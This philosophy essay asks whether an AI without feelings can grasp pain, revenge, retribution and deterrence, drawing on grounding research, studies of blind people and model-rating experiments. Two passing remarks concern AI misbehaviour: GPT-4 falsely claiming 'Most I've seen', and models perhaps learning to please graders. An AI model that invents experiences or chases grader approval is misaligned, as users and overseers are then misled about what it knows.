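Suleyman argues that AI isn't conscious. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a model lacks the concept of pain. A simulated hurricane can't damage a roof, but it may well predict which roofs a real one will tear off, which is a good part of understanding hurricanes. Understanding a hurricane doesn't require being one. Some simulations also do the thing they simulate. For example, a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them. Whether having a concept is more like addition or more like a hurricane in this respect depends on what a concept is.

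### Concepts as patterns of inference

The main rival to concept empiricism is inferentialism, which holds that a concept is determined by the inferences people draw with it. Someone who hears that a court punished a man can infer that the court thought he had done wrong, that he would have preferred to avoid it and that a pardon would have spared him. On this view, a person has the concept of punishment if he reliably draws such inferences and other speakers can correct him when he makes a mistake, no matter what he feels as he draws them. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly thought that the meaning of a word lies in how a community uses it.

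In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) made an early attempt to apply a theory of this kind to language models. They argue that a concept consists entirely of its relations to other things. Fairness, for example, is defined by being partly impartiality, partly a standard for judging behaviour, and so on. A child who shouts "That's unfair!" is invoking all the norms about effort and reward that he has picked up. On this account, a society forms its values over a long history of disagreement. People have to rely on what they share to communicate, and bodily experience is particular to each person, so most of what a society means by its values ends up in its language. A model that learns the patterns in enough text therefore learns the concepts. They think that having no body is "almost required" for this.

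They deliberately set consciousness aside and ask whether models connect signs with what the signs stand for, instead of whether models have mental states.

Pock and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and no experiments. Their theory fits "proportionate", whose meaning a community largely settles by talking about it, better than "resentment", which people presumably felt long before they had a word for it. The theory also describes concepts as relations between *experiences*, and treats pieces of text as a model's experiences. If models have no experiences, the word has to mean something like "inputs". Pock and colleagues acknowledge that societies with mostly oral traditions will be missing from the text, which matters for revenge because many feuding societies wrote little down. And a model trained on both the Icelandic sagas and the Sermon on the Mount has plenty of material on revenge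 but no single judgment of it. Pock and colleagues consider these contradictions a strength, since a society's values are contradictory too.

Inferentialists can also argue the other way. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim means taking on a commitment. Other people can challenge the claim, ask for reasons and hold the speaker to the consequences. Fenoglio argues that when people talk to a language model, only the people do any of this. On this view, a chatbot that calls the farmer's fire revenge has not taken on a commitment. A better model would still lack a position in the social practice, which no test of ability can detect.

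A strict follower of Brandom could conclude that models have no concepts at all. That conclusion would reject the definition of having a concept as a set of abilities, and experiments can't settle that disagreement. But the objection doesn't depend on feelings, since a company can make promises and courts can hold it to them whether or not it feels anything. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine the same standing.

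### Tying words to the world

Inferences connect words with other words, and critics object that something must also connect words with things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would go from one string of characters to the next and never find out what any of them referred to. Harnad's *Language writ large* (2025) maintains that language models have no sensorimotor grounding, the ability to connect words with things through the senses and movement. It suggests that some of the apparent depth in their answers comes from constraints that exist in language itself at a large enough scale.

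One reply is that nobody knows how much of this grounding human concepts need. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argues that informed people can disagree about this, so a language model's lack of grounding doesn't automatically show that it lacks concepts. It is better to look for concepts on which ungrounded models do measurably worse. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people with senses and social lives wrote the text, so it already contains the results of their grounding, which models can use without being grounded themselves. On this view, models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, and only where people have written about a subject often, accurately and consistently. People also rely on others' knowledge in this way. As Hilary Putnam pointed out, a man who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because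 other people can tell them apart.

Grounding in this sense doesn't require feeling. A robot with a camera and an arm could connect "barn" and "fire" with barns and fires without experiencing anything. Words for inner states are harder to ground. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) contrasts senses such as sight, whose objects other people can generally observe too, with interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's own body. It suggests that interoceptive sensations are difficult to acquire from language alone, even the language of many people who have bodies. Rage is partly felt in the pulse and the stomach, so if this is right, revenge should be harder to learn from text than deterrence.

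### What people born blind know about colour

Concept empiricism predicts that people born blind cannot understand colour, and John Locke thought that no explanation could make them understand it. A man born blind might learn that marigolds are yellow but suppose that yellow was a texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture or colour.

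The blind and sighted participants' piles correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but at only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put the polar bear with the sheep and the swan, and the pig with the flamingo. The blind participants' piles contained no such groups.

This supports Locke less than it seems to. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, they should do best on whatever is easiest to put into words. Colour was by far the easiest of the three for sighted people to label, and blind people did worst on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Blind people sorted bats with mammals for texture and with birds for shape. Colour is harder to work out this way, because knowing that something is a bird doesn't tell you whether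 it is pink. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colours. If so, some of the gap may arise because people rarely mention typical colours, such as the white of swans.

Blind people do much better when there is a reason for an object's colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. The blind participants were less likely to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups judged that two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. A stop sign's colour serves a purpose, while a car can be any colour its buyer likes. The blind participants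 lacked some facts about colours but understood how colour works, which is roughly the reverse of what Locke expected.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked blind people, sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. Bright colours serve a purpose for half of the objects, such as a book of fairy tales, but not for the other half, such as an instruction manual. Blind people's estimates correlated with those of sighted people at 0.59, compared with 0.72 between two groups of sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of both blind and sighted people at about 0.5, and like the people, it gave more colours to the objects for which bright colours serve a purpose.

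When asked to explain their answers, blind participants tended to cite the maker's intentions, such as using colours to grab a child's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about instruction manuals with a sentence beginning "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. A chatbot's first-person statements about anger also call for caution, since it learned to talk from people who had been angry.

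Blind people's knowledge has another limit that matters for language models. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports an experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't think to use colour when sorting them into groups.

Someone who thinks suffering is special can reasonably reply that blind people still hear, touch, hurt and get angry, so they know what it is to have an experience and can think of sight as another one. A machine without consciousness has no experience to make the comparison with. People born unable to feel pain are a closer match to such a machine. Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer reported in 2006 that twelve such people rated the pain in situations described in words much as other people did, but gave lower and more variable ratings to video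 clips of injuries in which the victim showed no reaction. They seem to have learned what hurts largely from how other people talk and behave. But they too have known grief and fear, so only a system like GPT-4 tests what is possible with no experience at all. GPT-4 did somewhat worse than the blind participants but did not fail.

### What models recover from text

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales with ratings from more than 4,000 people. Seven scales measured qualities such as how good or bad, or how exciting, a word's meaning was, without mentioning any sense or movement. Six measured how much people experience a thing through a particular sense, including interoception, and five measured how much they experience it by using a part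 of the body.

Xu and colleagues compared four models with people on seven scales that mentioned no sense or movement. In 16 of these 28 comparisons, they found no evidence that a model agreed with a person less than people agreed with one another. The same was true of 4 out of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 out of 20 for movement. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that two of the models had learned from text alone and two from images as well, and that those with images did better on scales related to vision.

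The scale that matters most for punishment is valence, or how good or bad people consider a thing. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports correlations above 0.90 with human valence ratings for both GPT-4 and the text-only GPT-3.5. For ratings of how much people experience a thing with the foot or leg, the correlations were 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for GPT-3.5. The text-only model was much better at predicting what people like and dislike than what they do with their feet, which should surprise anyone who expected feelings to be the hardest thing to learn from text.

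This is still a modest achievement, because giving "funeral" a low score takes much less than understanding grief. Xu and colleagues also note that they classed emotion as non-sensory only because the questions didn't name a sense, and that emotions may well involve the body. That makes the results for interoception relevant. In the earlier version, GPT-4 agreed with individual people on this scale about as well as people agreed with one another, while GPT-3.5 did not. Images seem an unlikely source of knowledge about heartbeats, so GPT-4 probably got most of this from text.

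These are old models, and some of their weaknesses look fixable without a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' judgements about the senses. Qiu (2025) reports that human-like structure among concepts can emerge from predicting text alone, and that this structure closely matches patterns of human brain activity.

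A newer experiment asked models an open question and found a much larger difference. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, abstract nouns such as "justice" and asked what properties, situations or associations came to mind. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social life, and purely verbal association. Then they checked whether models and people used the same categories for the same words.

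The models' answers mostly didn't match people's. On a set of 293 nouns, the best model's correlation with people was 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave far more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer inner states and emotions. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. The results were much the same for a second set of words.

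When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to *rate* 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion and morality, the best one reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The models evidently had much of the information but didn't bring it up, like the blind participants who knew the colours of fruits but didn't sort by them. In both cases, lack of experience seems to affect what a person or model brings up unprompted more than what they know. But the models' omissions may have a more ordinary explanation: developers train them to answer like reference works, which define justice without mentioning how it feels to be cheated.

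### Deterrence, retribution and revenge

The argument from suffering does little to show that a system must have felt pain to have the concept of deterrence. The loss and the gain in Bentham's condition can be anything the target would choose to avoid or to get. A supermarket chain that stops selling alcohol to children after a heavy fine has been deterred, though it has no feelings. To have the concept, a system has to understand losses, beliefs and choices. To predict whether a threat will work on a human being, it also needs facts about feelings, for example that most people dread prison and that some respond to threats with fury. But it can use these as facts about causes and effects, as blind people do with facts about colour when they work out which kinds of object come in only one colour.

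Retribution involves suffering more directly, since a retributivist thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. But most of the concept concerns how the punishment relates to the wrong and the wrongdoer, which a system can work out without feeling anything. Feeling matters most in matching the punishment to the gravity of the wrong. To judge whether a year in prison is worse than the loss of a barn, one has to know how bad each is for the person who suffers it. People have written a great deal about prison and about losing their property, so a model has plenty of evidence about both. It would have less evidence about a new kind of punishment that nobody had yet described from experience.

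The argument is strongest in the case of revenge, because the concept refers to a felt grievance. If Rosebury is right that revenge is injury inflicted out of resentment, nobody can understand it without some understanding of resentment. That requires knowing what resentment is, what provokes it and what it makes people do. In the cases of the supposed lightning and the wrong man, the right description depends on who believed what and who meant to harm whom. A reader who has never held a grudge can follow all of that, but he can't call up the feeling and recognise it as the one the farmer has. He can still know what revenge is, whether Lewis or Jackson was right about Mary. On Lewis's view, the reader lacks only those abilities and no fact about revenge. On Jackson's 1982 view, the reader also lacks a fact about what it is like to want revenge.

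Someone who lacks the feeling could still make mistakes. Hume's mild man might think a fair payment for the barn would end the matter, and not understand why the farmer threw the money back. Reading about feuds would correct that mistake, but he might still underestimate an insult that no book describes. People who have the feeling also make mistakes, as the punishers in Zurich seem to have done about their own motives.

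The results of Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that language models make a different kind of error. A good model would probably answer, if asked directly, that the farmer may well be humiliated and lie awake picturing his neighbour's face, but if asked only what revenge brings to mind, it would be more likely to list "retaliation" and "justice" and omit the sleepless nights.

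## Whether judging what wrongdoers deserve requires emotion

A machine might understand revenge, retribution and deterrence, and be able to work out what follows if a wrongdoer deserves to suffer, but still have no way of knowing whether he does, because physical evidence of what he did doesn't show what he deserves. People who are sure that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer usually feel strongly about it too, and philosophers disagree about whether the feeling helps them to know this or only makes them confident. A machine without feelings would lack some of the evidence people have if feelings help, but it might judge better than people do if feelings mislead them.

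### Guilt and outrage as evidence

The American legal philosopher Michael Moore defended the feelings in "The Moral Worth of Retribution" (1987) and later essays. Retributivists need some defence of this kind because their view has a gap in it, as Rosebury (2011), in *Moore's Moral Facts and the Gap in the Retributive Theory*, explains. Someone who punishes to deter can admit that making a person suffer is bad and say that it prevents something worse. A pure retributivist thinks the suffering of a guilty person is good in itself, and has to say how guilt turns a bad thing into a good one. Rosebury sets out the argument Moore needs roughly like this:

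1. A man is morally responsible for a serious crime.
2. Anyone who is morally responsible for a serious crime deserves to have the state make him suffer for it.
3. The state ought to give such people what they deserve.
4. Therefore the state ought to make this man suffer.

Moore's evidence for the claim about desert is what decent people feel. In one of his examples, from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, an eight-year-old boy accidentally hurts a nobleman's dog. The nobleman locks the boy up overnight and in the morning sets his whole pack of dogs on him in front of his mother. Ivan Karamazov asks his gentle brother Alyosha whether the nobleman should be shot, and Alyosha says yes. Most readers feel the same. Moore thinks moral facts cause such feelings, which in turn cause our moral beliefs, so that "our emotions are often our best route to discovering the truth".

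Anger at other people's crimes is questionable evidence of what they deserve, because it is so often mixed with fear or cruelty. Moore therefore also asked his readers to imagine that they had done something terrible themselves. A decent man who had killed his girlfriend would feel crushing guilt and think he deserved punishment, even if he was certain never to kill again. Nobody can dismiss his guilt as a desire to see other people suffer. If he would deserve punishment, Moore argued, it is condescending to say that another adult who did the same thing would not.

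An unfeeling judge can't carry out Moore's exercise. It can read what people say they would feel, but this gives it only second-hand evidence. Such evidence is a disadvantage, though it can still be good. A man with no sense of smell can know about a gas leak because his wife smells it. He can't rely on her when she is out, and if two people disagree about the smell, he may not know which of them has a cold. Similarly, a machine would do worst with new kinds of wrong that nobody had reacted to yet, and with cases on which decent people disagree.

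All this assumes that Moore is right about what the feelings detect. Rosebury compares them with sight. A man who hallucinates a crashed car knows that his experience would be accurate only if a car were there. The members of a lynch mob feel that their victim deserves to hang, but if they are right about what he did, it is hard to say what else they could check to find out that their feeling was a moral hallucination. Moore's test is whether it is virtuous to have the feeling. Rosebury replies that we are sure Alyosha's anger is virtuous only if we already think the judgement behind it is correct.

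People who share Alyosha's reaction also disagree about what to conclude from it. Rosebury shares it, but he mostly wants the nobleman gone from the human race and cares less about making him suffer. He suggests that readers imagine themselves at the scene, where the law can do nothing, and that they might feel differently about a prisoner in the dock, at their mercy. The eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who believed that humans have a moral sense, thought that people who are calm want nobody to suffer unless the suffering serves the general happiness.

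These disagreements suggest that feelings are a better guide to whether someone did wrong than to what he deserves. Hardly anyone reads about the nobleman and concludes that he behaved acceptably. A machine without feelings may lack something useful for recognizing wrongdoing, but when it judges desert, it seems to lack a guide that leads careful people to different conclusions.

### Explaining the feelings away

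In *Retributivism*, the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie distinguishes three principles. Negative retributivism holds that we must not punish the innocent, or punish the guilty more than they deserve. Permissive retributivism holds that we may punish the guilty. Positive retributivism holds that we ought to punish them, simply because they are guilty. Many people accept the negative principle but are much less sure of the positive one once they set deterrence aside.

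Mackie thinks all the attempts to justify positive retributivism fail. One is that the criminal repays a debt to society. But a prisoner whose suffering benefits nobody repays nobody, just as a man who owes Smith ten dollars doesn't repay him by throwing ten dollars away. Another is that punishment removes the unfair advantage the criminal gained by breaking the rules. This would mean that a businessman who wins a $100,000 contract by speeding to the meeting should be fined $100,000, while a one-dollar fine would be enough for someone who murders a blind man to rob him of a dollar.

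People go on feeling that wrongdoers ought to suffer anyway, and Mackie thinks biology and social life explain why. His evolutionary account of resentment resembles McCullough and colleagues' later account of revenge, but he also argues that members of a group benefit by resenting injuries on one another's behalf. They do this only for some kinds of harm. For example, people share resentment of theft but not of commercial competition, even though a shopkeeper can lose more money to a competitor than to a thief. Mackie concludes that retributive attitudes make good sense as feelings but very little sense as perceptions of an objective truth.

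The psychologist Joshua Greene makes a sharper version of the argument in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008). He imagines a woman called Alice who goes on many dates and explains her verdict on each man by traits such as his wit or self-absorption. A friend notices that she has liked every man who is at least six foot four and nobody shorter. Without examining Alice's reasons, the friend can conclude that she is rationalising. Greene thinks philosophers who defend desert are doing the same, because their theories justify the punishments that people already favoured out of anger. He argues that natural selection gave people a direct desire to punish because this was simpler than making them want future cooperation and work out when punishment would secure it. It would be quite a coincidence if this desire matched an independent truth about who deserves what.

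Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It traces a belief to a cause that would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. It doesn't show that the belief is false, so a retributivist could accept the whole history and still be right, but he would need evidence other than his feelings.

The urge to punish seems to arise even where nobody deserves punishment. Kraaijeveld (2019) recounts in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Unless their real target was the company, their anger was not a response to anyone deserving punishment.

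The American philosopher Gregg Caruso, in *Morality is motivated by getting revenge*, calls the urge for revenge the "strike-back emotion" and says that people share it with other animals. He thinks it makes people need to believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer just because they knowingly did wrong. He argues separately that this belief is false because everything people do ultimately results from their genes, upbringing and circumstances, none of which they control. Daniel Dennett disagreed with him in a debate that Waters describes in *On Retributive Punishment*. Dennett thought that people can be responsible even if physics fixes the future, because they have evolved the ability to foresee bad outcomes and avoid them.

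Nobody needs to feel anger or guilt to follow this dispute about free will, so a machine could assess it as well as its reasoning allowed. If Caruso is right, no wrongdoer deserves to suffer, and Moore's guilty man is mistaken in thinking that he does.

### Whether debunking goes too far

Natural selection also explains why people think pain is bad, since animals that didn't mind being injured left fewer descendants. If a useful origin is enough to discredit a belief, then the belief that suffering is bad is discredited too, and with it the reason for deterring arson. Selim Berker, Guy Kahane and others have raised this objection against Greene. In *The Evolution of Retribution* (2017), Wiegman tries to build a debunking argument that avoids it.

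He imagines Geppetto designing a cyborg boy, Pinocchio, who will be scrawny and therefore a target for bullies. Geppetto gives him a strong urge to resist them, however badly he gets hurt at the time, because bullies will eventually find someone easier to pick on. Pinocchio doesn't know this plan. To him, standing up to a bully seems worth doing even if it does no good. Once he learns why Geppetto gave him the urge, he should stop treating it as evidence that resistance has a value apart from its results.

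Wiegman thinks anger puts people in Pinocchio's position, because it evolved due to the good effects of punishment but makes punishment seem right regardless of those effects. He argues that the belief that pain is bad has no such mismatch, since it isn't a belief that an action has value apart from its consequences. He adds that Pinocchio may have good reason to keep resisting bullies. A court could likewise keep giving offenders the sentences they seem to deserve because the practice works well, without believing that desert matters in itself.

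His reply only partly saves the belief about pain. Pain seems bad in itself, even to someone who knows it doesn't signal an injury. Yet natural selection presumably made it seem bad because this helped animals avoid injuries, which looks a lot like Pinocchio's situation. The obvious answer is that anyone in pain can tell directly that it is bad, without relying on an inherited opinion. But then a judge that has never been in pain lacks the best evidence that suffering matters. It would depend on people for its views about welfare, just as it would on Moore's argument for its views about desert.

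A judge without feelings can also make the mistakes that angry people make. Many of the people whose writing a language model learns from were angry when they wrote it. If anger distorts human verdicts, a model trained on those verdicts may reproduce the distortion without feeling any anger. Lacking anger protects a judge from these mistakes only if it can reach a verdict without copying people who feel anger.

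### Taking a verdict on trust

Philosophers who write about people who copy moral verdicts call a moral claim given without reasons, such as "he deserves two years", pure moral testimony. Most people would take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but according to *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013), it seems odder to take her word on whether it is wrong to eat them, even if she is right and one could gain knowledge by trusting her.

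Hills thinks the explanation is that testimony can pass on knowledge but not usually understanding. Consider the verdict that the neighbour deserves to lose no more than one barn, and the reason that he burned only one. To understand why the verdict is true, a person has to accept both, and in the right circumstances be able to:

- follow somebody else's explanation of the verdict;
- explain it in his own words;
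- draw the verdict from the reason;
- draw the right verdict from a similar reason in a similar case;
- supply the reason when told the verdict;
- supply the reason for a similar verdict in a similar case.

Someone who has only memorised the verdict won't know what to say when the case changes, for example if the neighbour was twelve years old, was drunk, or thought the barn was his own.

Several philosophers think trusting moral testimony is less problematic than this suggests. Paulina Sliwa points out that many of the standard examples are odd for other reasons. Anyone who has to ask whether killing innocent people is wrong gives us cause for worry, whatever he does with the answer, and eating meat is so controversial that it is hard to find a reliable person to ask. Karen Jones describes a man called Peter who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. She thinks he should believe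 women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why. Julia Markovits compares acting on moral testimony to taking medicine on a doctor's advice, which a patient can do for a good reason.

Peter is a useful comparison for a machine that lacks the moral emotions Moore describes. Peter misses something that other people can pick out, and he judges better when he trusts them. But he needs their help again in each difficult case, which is Hills's point about understanding.

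Sliwa later made a different objection in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017). She argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list leaves out the importance of first-personal experience in acquiring it. On this view, a machine that could do everything on the list might still lack moral understanding. But if moral understanding is this ability, experience matters as a way of acquiring it, and there may be other ways.

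Some of a language model's moral training is very close to pure testimony, because graders may prefer one answer to another without saying why. But the text the model first learned from is full of reasons. When an appeal court shortens a sentence, for example, it explains what the trial judge gave too much weight. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes teaching by transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives him knowledge of his own. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that testimony can be a source of understanding when the learner isn't merely deferring. Training on thousands of reasoned judgments is more like studying law than memorising a list of penalties.

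Children also learn much of their morality from approval and scolding before anyone gives them reasons, so this kind of training doesn't by itself rule out understanding. Understanding depends on whether the learner can go on to handle new cases for the right reasons. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that this doesn't require consciousness, because a system could recognise that an act would hurt someone, count this as a reason against it and change its decision without feeling anything. Semler nevertheless concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked moral understanding. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes an experiment in which several models of early 2025 did worse than people when irrelevant details surrounded the morally relevant ones. Much more capable models have since replaced those systems.

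A system that reasons without feeling is well suited to some of the work of sentencing. It can argue that burning a barn with a family asleep in the loft deserves more punishment than burning an empty one, and it can notice when a court has treated two similar arsonists differently. Deriving the number of years is much harder. The penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch distinguished ranking crimes against one another from setting the severity of the whole scale. Human judges, too, mostly accept the scale set by statutes, guidelines and earlier sentences. If Moore is right, they could recognize through their feelings that the whole scale was too lenient or too harsh, which a machine would have to learn from them.

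### Deterrence and the innocent man

Whether a punishment deters is mostly a question about causes and effects. Under Bentham's condition, the probability and severity of punishment are interchangeable, since doubling either doubles the expected loss. But offenders don't seem to respond equally to both. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent evidence for the effect of certainty, particularly the certainty of being caught, than for that of severity. A possible reason is that someone deciding whether to commit a crime gives little weight to an eleventh year in prison.

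Harsher sentences can still deter crime. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for another felony. In 2007, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared these people with others who had been tried for two serious offences but convicted of only one. They estimated that the threat reduced felony arrests among people with two strikes by 17 to 20%.

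Experiments can measure the effect of a threat more directly. Wiegman describes one by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), in which groups of four players each received 20 units of money. For every unit a player put into a shared project, all four players got 0.4, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. If everyone put in all their money, each player ended with 32. If one player kept his 20 while the other three put in everything, he ended with 44 and the others each ended with 24.

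By the sixth round, 58.9% of players were contributing nothing. In another version, players could pay one unit to reduce another player's earnings by three. In the sixth round of that version, 38.9% contributed everything and 77.8% contributed at least 15. A researcher who had never been angry could have designed this experiment and understood the result. The players' anger matters here as a cause of punishment, and the researcher can measure it with a questionnaire, as Fehr and Gächter did.

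Knowing that a punishment would deter doesn't settle whether anyone should inflict it. Imagine a magistrate who can't find the arsonist burning barns in his valley. He has a tramp in the cells whom everyone else believes to be guilty, but he knows the tramp is innocent. He calculates that jailing the tramp for ten years would frighten the real arsonist into stopping, and would save twenty barns and probably a life. Even if he is right and nobody ever finds out, most people think jailing the tramp would be terribly wrong.

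His forecast leads to a verdict only if he adds a moral premise. He should jail the tramp if he may make one person suffer whenever this prevents greater suffering, but let him go if he must never punish the innocent. He can't learn which premise to accept from a study of deterrence, because both are compatible with the same facts about who burns barns and why. He needs a moral premise even when the man is guilty, since he still has to think that preventing fires justifies taking ten years of somebody's life.

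Mackie's negative retributivism would protect the tramp, and he thinks principles about individual rights support this view. He describes a compromise under which courts may punish only the guilty, only in proportion to their crimes, and only when punishment does some good. An unfeeling judge could apply this rule without deciding whether anyone positively deserves to suffer. Mackie expects most people to find the compromise unsatisfactory, because they want to tell the man in the dock that he deserves to be punished.

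Some utilitarians, who think that only the effects on everyone's welfare matter, hope to protect the tramp without appealing to rights. In 1955 John Rawls showed how they could. An institution that let officials secretly punish innocent people would be open to abuse and would leave everyone wondering whether they were next, so a society does better with a firm rule against it. This is a good reason not to set up such an institution, but it makes the tramp's safety depend on another forecast of consequences, and in his case nobody will find out what the magistrate did.

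Greene applies his debunking argument to much more than retribution. He thinks, for example, that evolution explains why people feel so strongly that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. People's horror at jailing the tramp could have a similar origin. If it does, a debunker has to either accept the magistrate's calculation or defend the tramp's rights without relying on that horror.

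Greene suspects that weighing harms is also an emotional process, in which feelings register how much each harm matters. A machine acting as magistrate could count the barns and the years in prison, but it would have to rely on other people, or on reasons they have given, to decide how many barns a year of the tramp's life is worth and whether it may make the trade at all.

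## Whether moral understanding requires caring

Suppose a machine acting as the magistrate lets the tramp go. It explains that he is innocent and that nobody may punish an innocent man to frighten a guilty one, and it reaches the same verdict in similar cases. By Hills's standard, it understands why the verdict is right. Some philosophers would say it still has no moral understanding, because it doesn't care what happens to the tramp.

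### A system to which nothing matters

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues for a view of this kind. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experience. A zombie might give to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble zombies in some respects, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail although there is nothing it is like to be an algorithm. She asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent, meaning someone who can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what he does. Her argument that it couldn't goes roughly like this:

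1. To act for a moral reason, an agent has to care about what the reason concerns.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care about anything.
3. Zombies and algorithms feel neither.
4. Therefore they can't act for moral reasons, and it makes no sense to hold them accountable.

In one of her examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. She says the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot doesn't know how aching arms feel and has no desire to relieve them. For a machine without feelings, values would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

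Véliz calls her view Humean. Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so a magistrate who knows the tramp is innocent will do nothing about it unless he also wants innocent people to go free. This shows that a moral agent needs desires, but it is less clear that they have to involve pleasure or pain. Hume wrote that some calm desires are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". He still counted them as feelings, but a philosopher who defines desire by what it makes people do can keep his theory of motivation without requiring feelings.

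The disagreement is largely about what it means for something to matter to a system. The tramp's innocence might matter to the magistrate in the sense that it reliably changes what he does, even when ignoring it would be easier, or in the sense that he would feel terrible about jailing the man. A machine could meet the first condition without feeling anything, but Véliz thinks morality requires feeling. If caring means being moved by moral considerations for their own sake, whether such a machine can care depends largely on whether "moved" describes a feeling or an influence on action.

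Some of her evidence is about what algorithms could do in 2021. She wrote that people can reprogram an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons, and that an algorithm can't decide to quit finding vulnerable people for worthless colleges to recruit. Today's language models often change their answers when a user gives them a good reason, and they refuse some tasks on moral grounds. Her examples now look dated, but this doesn't refute her argument, because she thinks even a zombie that behaved perfectly wouldn't be a moral agent.

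Véliz also predicts that machines will make mistakes because they follow substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to cause suffering might tell it never to make people cry, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but other cases would soon need exceptions too. Language models learn from examples and explanations as well as rules, so they are unlikely to make this mistake. They may still have learned a subtler substitute, such as doing whatever the people who graded their answers tended to like.

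Véliz concedes that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain to understand other people's. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour and want to help her. Véliz thinks it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, though people who have been through something similar usually understand better.

This makes her requirement much easier to meet, but also harder to explain. On her view, a man whose worst experience is toothache can understand the wrong done to a family burned out of their home. He must work most of it out from what he knows about families and homes. The toothache may still help, because he learned from it what it is like for anything to be bad at all. But a critic can ask why he needs that experience if he could have learned all the rest from other people.

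### Resentment and responsibility

The idea that feelings are part of holding people responsible comes mainly from the English philosopher P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson observed that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt. Resentment is a response to ill will or indifference towards oneself. Indignation is a similar response on someone else's behalf, and guilt is a response to one's own conduct. Strawson called these "reactive attitudes". He thought that holding people responsible is largely a matter of being prone to these attitudes, and that people don't need a theory of free will to justify them.

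People can set resentment aside in two ways. If a freak wind carried the sparks from the neighbour's stubble, the farmer may stop resenting him for the fire, but would still resent him if he had set it deliberately. If the neighbour was delusional, the farmer may stop seeing him as someone to resent at all. The farmer then takes what Strawson called the objective attitude, and thinks about how to treat the neighbour, restrain him or keep him away from matches.

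A machine without feelings would presumably have to take the objective attitude towards everyone. This wouldn't stop it from understanding deterrence, since a threat can be a way of managing somebody dangerous, but it would make retribution harder to understand. If Strawson is right, a machine could say that the neighbour deserves to lose a barn, but without indignation it wouldn't be holding him responsible the way people do.

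Some accounts of blame don't require indignation. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks blaming someone means judging that his attitudes have damaged your relationship with him and changing your own attitudes to match, for example by no longer trusting him. A machine could do something like this. Most defendants would rather have a judge who isn't indignant, although they may want one who is capable of indignation.

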